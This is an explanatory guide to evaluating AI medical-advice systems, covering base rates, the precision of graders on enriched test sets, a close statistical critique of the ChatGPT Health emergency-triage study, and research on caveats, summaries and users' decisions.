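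The test also works when nobody knows how strong the evidence is. Raising the base rate from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 11, from 1:99 to 1:9, so the odds in the model's answer should also rise 11-fold. If the model answers 60% and then 75%, its odds have only doubled, from 1.5 to 3, and it underweights the base rate. This assumes that the evidence is equally strong in both versions, so nothing else in the message should change.

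### When nobody states the base rate

People who ask for advice rarely supply a base rate, so the tester should repeat the test without one. The model then has to estimate the base rate itself, and the tester can ask for that estimate separately to see whether a poor answer came from a bad base rate or bad arithmetic. The tester shouldn't treat the probabilities the model gives to possible next words as this estimate. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* argues that they are not the same as the probability of a disease before testing.

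One difficulty is deciding which group the base rate should describe. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) includes a prompt instructing the model to start with how common the condition is in the general population, then update on the evidence. For the mushroom eater, the starting figure would be tiny, because most people haven't just eaten wild mushrooms. The model could still reach the right answer if it treated the meal as evidence, but it would badly underestimate the risk if it updated only on the vomiting.

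The base rate may be uncertain even for the right group. In the Slovak records, the share of death cap cases is 5% or 24%, depending on whether suspected cases count. With the invented likelihood ratio of 18, late vomiting would raise the risk to about 48% or 85%. The tester would have to accept a wide range of probabilities, but could still mark the action strictly, because both figures are far above the threshold.

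A tester can compare answers without knowing the true base rate. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* does this with people, comparing their decisions about diseases with low and high base rates. A tester could send a language model two messages describing the same symptoms, one after eating mushrooms from a forest and the other after eating mushrooms from a supermarket. The risk estimate should be clearly lower for the supermarket mushrooms.

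### What studies of language models have found

Earlier language models did badly on this kind of problem. *CogBias* cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. *BASIL* (2025) cites another in which models departed from Bayes' rule more than people did when updating beliefs.

Larger models seem to update their beliefs better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models from five families by comparing how much their beliefs changed after new evidence with the change Bayes' rule requires. The correlation was higher for larger models and for those with better scores on standard benchmarks. But a model can have a high correlation and still make a serious base-rate error. A model whose updates were all half the right size would have a perfect correlation, and so would one that updated correctly from a badly wrong starting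 probability.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that two models used base rates "quite accurately" when asked to reason, but judged someone else incompetent and immoral for doing the same in an equivalent scenario. The study concerned judgements about people, so its result may not apply to medical advice. If it does, a model used as a grader could mark down an answer for correctly saying that a danger is unlikely. A tester can check this by giving the grader a few answers that state a low probability but recommend the right action.

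Potash's results for the best recent models are more encouraging, though they come from prompts that supplied all the evidence.

Some tests of base-rate neglect measure something else. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) uses that label for a question about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. The question asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first option must be at least as likely because it includes the second, so a model can answer correctly without using a base rate. A model may also have memorised the answer, because the question is well known.

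A right answer can also come from bad reasoning. In *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (2025), researchers gave Gemini and ChatGPT a probability puzzle and told them to use natural frequencies. ChatGPT solved it twice, once with Bayes' theorem and once with counts out of 1,000. Gemini reached the right conclusion through a wrong argument that only partly used counts. Although this was a single puzzle, the result is a good reason to test with several base rates, because an answer that is right by luck at one will probably be wrong at another.

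### When half the test cases are poisonings

Testers often use a much higher proportion of emergencies than occurs in real use, because a realistic sample would contain too few to study. These *enriched* test sets are sensible for measuring sensitivity, but they can make a warning look much more reliable than it would be in real use.

Suppose a tester collects 500 people with amatoxin poisoning and 500 without it. Late vomiting occurs in 450 of the first group and 25 of the second, so it correctly indicates poisoning in 450 of 475 cases, or 95%. Among the poison centre's callers, the same sign was right only 15% of the time. This share is the *positive predictive value*, or *precision*. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula:

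precision = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

Here p is the share of true cases. Sensitivity and the false positive rate are the same in both groups, so the whole difference comes from p.

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which eleven teams built programs to spot early cancerous changes in images from patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The hidden test set had 3,232 images with such changes and 23,176 without, so about 12% were positive. When the researchers set the winning program to catch 90% of the positives, 32% of the images it flagged had such changes. When they resampled the images to match the ratio expected in routine check-ups, one positive to 100 negatives, that figure fell to 3.5%, and no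 team reached 4%.

A tester who knows the real base rate can correct for the enrichment without collecting new cases. In the mushroom test set, the odds of poisoning given late vomiting are 450:25, or 18:1. The real odds before any evidence are 1:99 instead of 1:1, so the corrected odds are 18:99, and the probability of poisoning falls from 95% back to 15%. The winning team made a similar adjustment to its program's outputs. The correction works only if the people in the test set resemble those in real use. If the 500 harmless cases were all obvious stomach bugs, both the false positive rate and the corrected number of false alarms would be too low.

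Norén, Meldau and Ellenius (2025), in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, warn about unrealistic proportions of true cases in test sets, which also often lack true cases that are difficult to recognise. In the mushroom example, those might include a poisoned person who fell ill after four hours, or one who never mentions mushrooms. They recommend examining individual cases as well as statistics, and provide a checklist for people who buy or build such systems. Their three case studies come from *pharmacovigilance*, the monitoring of medicines for side effects, and cover finding reports about pregnancy, removing names and finding duplicates.

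In *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, Meldau, Bista and colleagues (2024) tested a small language model on two sets of documents. In hospital records, where about one word in 70 was part of a name, 98.7% of the words the model flagged were names. In British side-effect reports, where about one word in 1,500 was part of a name, only 55% of the flagged words were names.

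The rarity of names explains only part of this drop. The model also made more errors on the side-effect reports than on the hospital records, catching 87% of the names instead of 97% and wrongly flagging 0.05% of other words instead of 0.02%. If its error rates had stayed the same, precision would still have fallen to about 78% because names were rarer. The rest of the drop came from the model's worse performance, which a tester would miss by attributing the whole drop to the base rate.

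Whether 55% precision is good enough depends on how serious each kind of error is. Wrongly hiding a word seldom matters, and the model removed clinically relevant information from fewer than 1% of the reports, but missing a name could expose a patient. Adding hand-written rules caught one surname the model had missed but cut precision to 26%. Norén and colleagues recommend setting performance targets according to how serious the errors are, much as the 1% threshold for going to hospital depends on how serious it would be to miss a poisoning.

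*A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) measured precision without an enriched test set. The program it tested searches a database of millions of reports for those that describe the same patient and event. Several of the reference sets contained only true duplicates, so they could show how many duplicates the program missed but not how many false alarms it raised. The researchers therefore ran the program on random pairs of reports until it had flagged 100 pairs, and a doctor checked those. For drug reports this took 20.5 billion pairs, and 54 of the 100 flagged were real duplicates.

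Their results also show that overall precision can hide a failure in one group. An older program had a precision of 41% overall, but when the doctor checked 15 flagged pairs from each of two African countries, none of the 30 was a duplicate. The older program used worldwide reporting patterns, which didn't fit those countries. With the new program, 6 of 15 pairs from one country and 13 of 15 from the other were duplicates.

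### When most of the grader's alarms are false

A model that grades answers also detects rare events, so the same arithmetic applies. Suppose 10 of 100,000 answers are dangerous, and the grader catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 99,890 | about 99,891 |

Only 9 of the 109 flagged answers, or about 8%, are dangerous. A tester who reported every flag as a failure would overstate the failure rate 11-fold. False alarms can also hide a change for the worse. If a new version of the model gave 20 dangerous answers instead of 10, the number of flags would rise by only 8%, from 109 to about 118.

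In principle, the tester can correct the count:

real failure rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

With the figures above, this gives 10 in 100,000. But the result is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If that rate is really 0.09% and the tester believes it is 0.1%, the grader will flag about 99 answers and the formula will give a failure rate slightly below zero. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), a study of estimating a condition's prevalence from an imperfect test, calls specificity (one minus the false positive rate) the limiting factor when the condition is rare. Measuring a 0.1% false positive rate with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take about 100,000 safe answers.

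It is much easier to have experts check the flagged answers, as Barrett and colleagues did. Even a grader with low precision saves a lot of work, since the experts read 109 answers instead of 100,000. *Automating the Expert Eye* (2026) found a similar benefit with a program that looks for a rare pattern in laboratory force measurements. Only 12 of the program's 89 flags were correct, but it found 12 of the 13 true cases, and the researchers did not have to inspect the other 881 measurements.

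A second grader can reduce false alarms, but only if it makes different mistakes. With the same error rates and fully independent errors, it would confirm about eight of the nine dangerous answers and almost none of the safe ones. If it repeated half of the first grader's false alarms, about 50 safe answers would still be flagged and precision would be about 14%. In either case it would discard about one dangerous answer, so experts should check at least some of the flags on which the graders disagree.

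To estimate what share of dangerous answers the grader catches, the tester can mix in answers that experts already know to be dangerous and count how many it flags. Checking only flagged answers can't reveal the failures the grader missed, and reading unflagged answers at random would find few of them, because only about one in 100,000 is dangerous. The planted answers should include subtle failures, such as one that recommends hospital but adds that there is no need to go if the vomiting stops. If they are all obvious, the grader's sensitivity will look better than it is.

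*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical laboratories, recommends reporting precision, the rates of false alerts and missed cases, the number of alerts per specimen tested and the work needed to review them. A report on the invented grader might state that it flagged 109 of 100,000 answers, that toxicologists confirmed nine, and that it caught 45 of 50 planted failures. The best estimate is 10 dangerous answers per 100,000, but with only nine confirmed failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 19, even if the grader's sensitivity is exactly 90%.

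## A worked case: testing ChatGPT Health on emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. The next month, news outlets reported that it missed more than half of medical emergencies. The figure came from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York had just published in *Nature Medicine*. They released their vignettes and ChatGPT Health's answers, so anyone can trace the figure to its source.

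### How the test worked

The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They made 16 variants of each of these 60 versions by changing four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether the message included a misleading remark (such as a friend saying it was nothing serious), and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of transport. ChatGPT Health answered each variant once, between 9 and 11 January, for a total of 960 answers.

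Every message asked for a short explanation, a confidence rating and one of four letters: A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24–48 hours) or D (go to the emergency room now). It also told the model to use only the information provided, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

Three physicians independently decided which letter was right for each vignette, and they agreed closely (kappa 0.90). They settled on one letter for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring letters for the other half. The main figures come from the 30 vignettes with a single right answer.

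### Whether 35% and 48% are failure rates

The abstract says that the most dangerous failures were at the extremes, "nonurgent presentations (35%) and emergency conditions (48%)". The full results show that these percentages are accuracy rates, although the abstract's wording makes them look like failure rates.

| Right advice | Answers | Right | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
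| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% | – |
| B: doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| D: emergency room now | 64 | 48.4% | – | 51.6% |

Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, read the 35% correctly. Others got the percentages right but misdescribed the errors. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) says that ChatGPT Health told 64.8% of low-risk people to seek immediate care, but most of those answers advised a routine visit to a doctor, and none advised the emergency room. Youcanknowthings' *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies* says that over half of the emergency patients were "told to stay home", but every wrong answer advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, which could still be a deadly delay.

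The 64.8% also combines two different results. Among answers to non-urgent cases, 95.3% were too urgent when the vignette gave only symptoms, compared with 34.4% when it included test results. People who ask a chatbot about a sore throat rarely have test results, so the higher figure is closer to ordinary use.

### From 52% to two patients

The 64 emergency answers came from only four vignettes about two patients. One was a 36-year-old man with an asthma attack that his inhaler had not stopped. The other was a 23-year-old man with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Variants of the vignettes changed the patients' race and sex. The study's supplement gives the number of misses for each vignette.

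| Vignette | Missed (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 |
| Asthma, with test results | 13 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 |
| Total | 33 of 64 (51.6%) |

ChatGPT Health missed the asthma attack 88% of the time and the ketoacidosis 16% of the time. The headline figure of 52% is the average of these two rates, so adding or removing one illness could have changed it greatly.

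The 64 answers also contain much less information than answers to 64 separate cases would. If the correlation between variants of a vignette is 0.5 (an assumed value), the effective sample size is 64 / (1 + 15 × 0.5), or about 7.5. The 95% margin of error is then roughly 36 percentage points, compared with 12 for 64 independent answers. Even this calculation overstates the information in the answers, because the two versions of each scenario describe the same illness.

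One of the journal's reviewers noticed the problem, writing in the published reviews that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations don't affect its answers. The researchers agreed. The same reviewer had earlier questioned whether four emergency vignettes could support the main claim. In response, the researchers tested four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room in all 128 answers.

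Adding these answers to the original 64 would lower the miss rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. But that figure is no better as an estimate of the share of real emergencies ChatGPT Health would miss, because neither set is a random sample of the emergencies people ask about. The researchers chose the extra cases because they were classic examples, and tested them more than two weeks later, possibly on a different version of the model.

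The results do support the narrower claim that in January 2026 ChatGPT Health recognised several textbook emergencies but usually underrated one worsening asthma attack. Ramaswamy and colleagues think it fails when the danger lies in where an illness is heading rather than in how the patient looks now. If so, it might also underrate the danger to the mushroom eater whose vomiting has stopped. But two illnesses are weak evidence for a general pattern, and one of them, ketoacidosis, fits the pattern poorly because ChatGPT Health never missed it when given only the symptoms.

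### Why an odds ratio of 11.7 does not mean 12 times more likely

The abstract also reports that advice shifted significantly when family or friends played the symptoms down, with an odds ratio of 11.7. This result covers only the 30 vignettes with two acceptable letters. ChatGPT Health's advice changed in 8 of 240 answers without such a remark (3.3%) and in 32 of 240 with one (13.3%), so a change was four times as likely with a remark, not 12 times as the odds ratio might suggest.

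The *odds* of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds here are 8/232 = 0.034 without a remark and 32/208 = 0.154 with one, so the simple odds ratio is about 4.5. For rare events, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the probabilities.

The reported figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that compares answers within the same scenario. Answers change much more easily in some scenarios than in others, and pooling the scenarios lowers the odds ratio. Suppose, with invented figures, that a remark raises the chance of a change from 50% to 92% in one scenario and from 1% to 10.6% in another. The odds ratio is about 11.7 in both. But the average chance of a change only doubles, from 25.5% to about 51%, which gives an odds ratio of about 3.

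Readers could also misunderstand what changed, because the figure counts changes in either direction and some of the remarks were false alarms rather than reassurance. Of all 40 changes, only 21 were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 answers that changed after a misleading remark, 30 were still within the range the physicians accepted.

There was no sign that the remarks caused ChatGPT Health to miss emergencies. In the vignettes whose only right answer was C or D, it under-triaged 13.4% of cases with a remark and 17.9% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

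### The case for taking the study seriously

The asthma failure is still concerning, even though the numbers are small. ChatGPT Health often mentioned the warning signs in its explanations and then dismissed them. In one case, it noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of not breathing well enough, but then treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that no experienced clinician would delay care for such a patient. They also point out that real users often give less clear and complete information than their vignettes did.

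Another of their findings doesn't depend on anyone's choice of letter. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a suicide crisis line number. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message gave only symptoms, but in none when the message also included normal blood results. Normal blood results don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, so this is the kind of contradiction a consistency check is meant to find.

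After a reviewer asked for more cases, the researchers tested seven suicide-risk scenarios in two versions each. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes, so it was clearly unreliable. In Mount Sinai's press release for the study, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), one of the researchers says the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the evidence for that is weaker. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers when the patient had a specific method in mind and in 23 of 96 when an actively suicidal patient did not. In each group, all the answers with the banner came from a single scenario, and two scenarios are too few to show that the banner systematically appeared more often when the risk was lower.

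The press release mentions 60 scenarios and 960 interactions but omits that only four of the vignettes behind the main figure were emergencies. It also says that about 40 million people were using ChatGPT Health every day, but the KIOS public radio report *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* gives that figure for health questions to ChatGPT as a whole.

OpenAI welcomed the research but said it didn't reflect how people use the product. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said that ChatGPT Health was built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that access was limited while OpenAI worked on its safety. Pulse reports that OpenAI continuously updates the model, but only retesting it on the same vignettes would show whether later versions do better.

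The objection about follow-up questions is reasonable, because the prompt prohibited them. But real conversations might not go better, since lay users in another trial often chose the wrong next step after talking to a chatbot.

### Forced letters and free text

One reviewer suggested letting ChatGPT Health answer in its own words and having someone convert the answers into letters. The researchers still required it to answer with a letter because that made the results easier to reproduce, and they listed this as a limitation. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the format matters. It used general-purpose models because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia, where the team works.

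In their first study, the researchers wrote 17 scenarios with the help of language models and tested five models on them. The models scored 6.4 percentage points higher on ordinary patient-style messages than on prompts with exam-style instructions like those in the original study. The biggest difference came from an asthma case, which each model answered 25 times in each format.

| Model | Sent to emergency care, forced letter | Sent to emergency care, free text |
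|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 (0%) | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 (16%) | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 (24%) | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 25 of 25 |

An early version of the paper, based on this study alone, concluded that the format, not the models' capability, caused the failures. But the study used new vignettes instead of the originals. Its ketoacidosis patient, for example, had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting, which made the emergency much easier to recognise.

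The latest version adds a second study that uses the 60 original vignettes, but only the variant of each in which the patient is a white man and there is no misleading remark or obstacle to care. Six models answered each vignette in four formats. The vignette was either in its original wording or rewritten in the style of a patient, and the model either had to answer with a letter or could answer in free text. The medical facts were the same in every format.

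| Wording | Answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time free text made the results worse, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues say their earlier conclusion does not hold in general. The format changed overall accuracy by less than six percentage points but tripled the under-triage of emergencies, so a tester who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed most of the effect.

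Every free-text answer counted as under-triaging the rewritten emergencies got a C. For the asthma patient with no test results, the models typically advised being seen within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency room. For the matching ketoacidosis patient, they advised checking his blood sugar and ketones (acids that build up without insulin), being seen that day, and going to the emergency room if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The scale has no letter for "today", so the graders had to choose between "within 24–48 hours" and "now".

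Two language models graded the answers, with instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if things changed. These instructions left a lot of room for interpretation. When six models gave free-text answers to the original ketoacidosis message without test results, one grader counted one answer as emergency advice and the other counted five.

### What the physician found

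To check the graders, Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a physician label 24 answers without seeing the graders' letters. The researchers chose many of these answers because the graders had disagreed on them. The graders did badly at first. The physician matched at least one of them on 14 of 23 answers and both on only four.

The researchers then asked the physician what the model had literally recommended in 15 of the disputed answers and, separately, what the patient should do. The physician agreed with at least one grader about the model's recommendation every time, and with both on ten. But the physician's own choice for the patient fell within the original study's accepted range on only six of the 15. Most of the remaining disagreement was therefore about the reference standard rather than how the graders had read the answers. However, matching at least one of two graders is easy when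 they disagree, so it doesn't show that either is reliable alone.

The physician, who has worked in emergency departments, also rated 20 of 23 answers as safe and did not accept D as the only defensible label for the asthma patient. This contradicts the original study's claim that no experienced clinician would delay. Neither side has settled the matter. The original three physicians agreed closely, but one of them had compiled the guidelines that all three used, so their verdicts weren't fully independent. Only one physician checked the graders, and that physician co-authored the reply. A new panel unconnected to either team could decide whether "be seen today" is acceptable for this patient.

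### What the reply leaves open

The reply shows that the same models can have very different miss rates on the same medical facts depending on the answer format. It doesn't show how much of the difference comes from scoring, because each format produced new answers and the models may actually have given less urgent advice in free text. Experts could test this by reading the explanations in ChatGPT Health's 33 wrong answers, without seeing the chosen letters, and judging how soon each explanation advised the patient to get help.

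The reply also can't show that ChatGPT Health is safer than the original study suggests. On the four emergency messages that both studies used, ChatGPT Health missed one (25%) and the six models missed 17%. Four messages are far too few to tell whether its miss rate differs from theirs.

The second study may also have made the models look better by using only the plainest variant of each vignette, which had no misleading remarks. In a smaller test, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 variants of the ketoacidosis message without test results. It recommended emergency care in all eight variants without a misleading remark, but in only one of the eight that had one. The original study found no such effect in ChatGPT Health's answers to clear cases, so testers need to check each model separately.

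The format can't explain everything either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) cites a test of OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, on the original benchmark. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies, compared with 51.6% for ChatGPT Health. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few vignettes, but the result suggests that the choice of product matters too.

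### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

Weilnhammer and colleagues tested 15 general-purpose chatbots in March and April 2026 on 112 mental health vignettes, 28 of them emergencies. They used a similar four-letter scale, except that B meant seeing a doctor within a week. The chatbots missed the emergency in 23 of 415 answers, or 5.5%, each time advising the person to be seen within 24–48 hours.

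The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8% to 15.9%. It is wide because the researchers took into account that every chatbot received the same vignettes. Treating the 415 answers as independent would have given an interval of about 4% to 8%.

The chatbots' errors followed nearly the opposite pattern to ChatGPT Health's. The chatbots did best on emergencies (94% right) and worst on cases that could wait up to a week (20% right), and in 97% of their errors they advised more urgent care than the case needed. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more. The low miss rate is therefore partly due to caution, and may not mean the chatbots were good at telling emergencies from other problems.

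The answer format made little difference here. When the researchers removed the letters and asked for a one-sentence recommendation, the chatbots recognised 96% of emergencies. Testers should try both formats, because they can't assume that free text will raise or lower the miss rate.

The chatbots also rated their own confidence, and it was high in 95.6% of the answers with a rating, including all 23 missed emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues told their reviewers that ChatGPT Health's confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and that the difference was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for the difficulty of the vignettes. Neither users nor testers can rely on stated confidence to identify dangerous answers.

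The miss rate in real use may be higher than 5.5%. A language model wrote the messages, which contained every relevant fact and were typically about 560 words long, far more than most people in a crisis would write. The right answers are also open to dispute, since pairs of clinicians who rated the same vignette agreed only 63% of the time. Among vignettes that at least 75% of clinicians rated as emergencies, the miss rate was 8.1%. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

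Newer models still miss some emergencies. In their test of breathing problems, Xiao and colleagues found under-triage rates of 8% to 22%, and they classed some of these errors as severe. ChatGPT-5.5 made one severe error in 50 emergencies, Gemini 3.5 Flash made three and Grok 4.1 made five. None of these tests examined a later version of ChatGPT Health.

### Questions to ask about a headline

Suppose a headline reads "AI chatbot sends 40% of mushroom poisoning victims home" (an invented example). The details needed to judge it are often in the paper's methods or supplement, as they were for ChatGPT Health, and a reader should look for answers to these questions:

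- **How many separate cases were there?** The 40% could be 40 of 100 answers about only five patients, with two of the patients responsible for every failure.
- **Which cases were they?** A test made up of patients whose vomiting has stopped would be much harder than one in which everyone is still ill.
- **What counted as sending someone home?** It might include "phone a poison centre now" or "be seen today".
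- **Who chose the right answers?** If toxicologists outside the research team would have accepted some of the "wrong" advice, the 40% is too high.
- **How did the chatbot have to answer?** It may have had to pick a letter without asking when the person ate the mushrooms.
- **Which product and version did the researchers test?** A result for a general model may not apply to a health product built on it, or to next month's update.
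- **How often did it send people to hospital unnecessarily?** A chatbot could bring the 40% down to zero by sending everyone.
- **How did people do on the same cases?** Without a comparison, the 40% is hard to interpret.

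## Testing whether people notice and heed caveats

The studies of ChatGPT Health and other chatbots graded the advice itself but didn't test what people would do after reading it. Whether a caveat works depends largely on the reader, who has to notice the condition, work out whether it applies and act on it. A caveat can fail at any of these three steps, and each needs its own test.

| Failure | In the mushroom case | How to measure it |
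|---|---|---|
| The model omits a caveat | The answer never warns that feeling better proves nothing | Compare answers with a list of caveats that experts wrote for each case |
| The model drops a caveat it was given | A poison centre's web page says to go to hospital even if the vomiting stops, but the model's summary leaves this out | Put a known caveat in the source or the user's message and check whether it survives |
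| The reader ignores a caveat | The person reads the warning, feels better and stays at home | Show the caveat to some people and not to others, then compare what they do |

If a tester records only that the person stayed at home, the developer won't know whether to fix the model's knowledge, its summaries or the wording of its warnings.

### Caveats that models leave out

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted how often AI models' answers include a warning that the model isn't a doctor. They collected 500 medical questions that people type into search engines, 100 on each of five subjects, including emergencies and mental health. They asked each model every question three times and searched the answers for explicit disclaimers, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice".

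Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models. The decline was less smooth than these averages indicate, because the 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone and most of the 2024 average comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers. Across all years, 4.8% of answers to emergency questions included a disclaimer, compared with 12.6% of answers to mental health questions.

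Sharma and colleagues see the decline in disclaimers as a danger to patients, but what patients most need is a warning about their illness. The study did not count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer, so "go to hospital now" would count as an answer without one. "I'm an AI, not a doctor, but this sounds like a stomach bug" would count as an answer with a disclaimer, even though it could kill the mushroom eater. The figures show that models stopped describing their own limits, but not how often they leave out a warning about the illness.

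To measure whether a model gives the right caveats, an expert panel can list those each case requires before anyone sees the answers. The test also needs cases where the caveat would be pointless, to catch a model that attaches every warning to every answer. Hypothetically, a model might warn about an apparent recovery in 45 of 50 cases that need the warning and in 40 of 50 that don't. It would omit only 10% of the needed warnings, but the likelihood ratio would be 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, so readers could infer almost nothing from the warning about whether they are in danger.

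### Caveats that summaries drop

Models often answer by summarising something else, such as a web page or a research paper, and the limits stated there can disappear on the way. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary can claim more than its source:

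- It drops a quantity, so that a finding about some patients becomes a finding about patients in general.
- It changes the past tense to the present, so that "the drug reduced pain" in one trial becomes "the drug reduces pain".
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

Dropped quantities were the most common of the three. The next table shows how many conclusions were broad in at least one of these ways when three of the models summarised 100 medical abstracts. Only 20 of the original abstracts had such a conclusion.

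| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse. Lowering the models' *temperature*, which controls how random their output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but people usually can't change this setting in an ordinary chat window. Claude models added few or no broad conclusions in most conditions, while Llama 3.3 70B added them to about 70% of summaries. All ten models are now outdated, so the differences between prompts and between models are more useful than the rates.

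For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries by medical experts. The odds of containing broad conclusions were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. They report this as nearly five times more likely, which overstates the difference, as an odds ratio also did in the ChatGPT Health study. If half of the experts' summaries had broad conclusions (an invented figure), an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 83% of the models' did, or 1.7 times as many.

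Some of these changes are harmless, since a reader may reasonably want to know what a drug does and not only what it did in one trial. The researchers measured departures from the source, not whether the broader claim was true. A tester who cares about safety can instead plant specific caveats in the source. For the mushroom example, the source might be a poison centre's page saying that patients often feel better after a day while their liver is failing. The grader should check the summary's meaning, not just its key words, because "patients often feel better after a day" keeps half of the caveat and reverses its effect.

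The same method works for facts that the user supplies. The tester can have the user mention early in a conversation that their daughter ate the same meal, and then ask several other questions. The tester then checks whether the final advice still covers the daughter.

### How people did with a chatbot's help

Testing for the third failure requires human participants. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) summarises the largest trial of chatbots as medical advisers for the public, which had 1,298 participants from the United Kingdom. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Each participant read about a patient, then said what might be wrong and what to do, such as see a family doctor or call an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a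 control group that could use any source. Most of the control group searched the web.

When researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that they recommended the right action a little over 56% of the time. People who used the same models identified the conditions less than 35% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time, no better than the control group.

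Safety depends more on the action people choose than on the diagnosis, and the gap for action was only about 12 percentage points, although the gap of about 60 points for diagnosis has drawn most of the attention. The models alone were wrong about the action more than four times in ten, so even participants who followed them perfectly would often have made the wrong choice. The trial is strong evidence that good test scores don't guarantee good decisions by users, but much weaker evidence about caveats, because it tested the whole conversation at once.

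The transcripts show some reasons for the loss. About half of the mistakes seemed to come from participants leaving out important facts, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Bean and colleagues also found that the chatbots often mixed good and bad recommendations, which participants struggled to tell apart.

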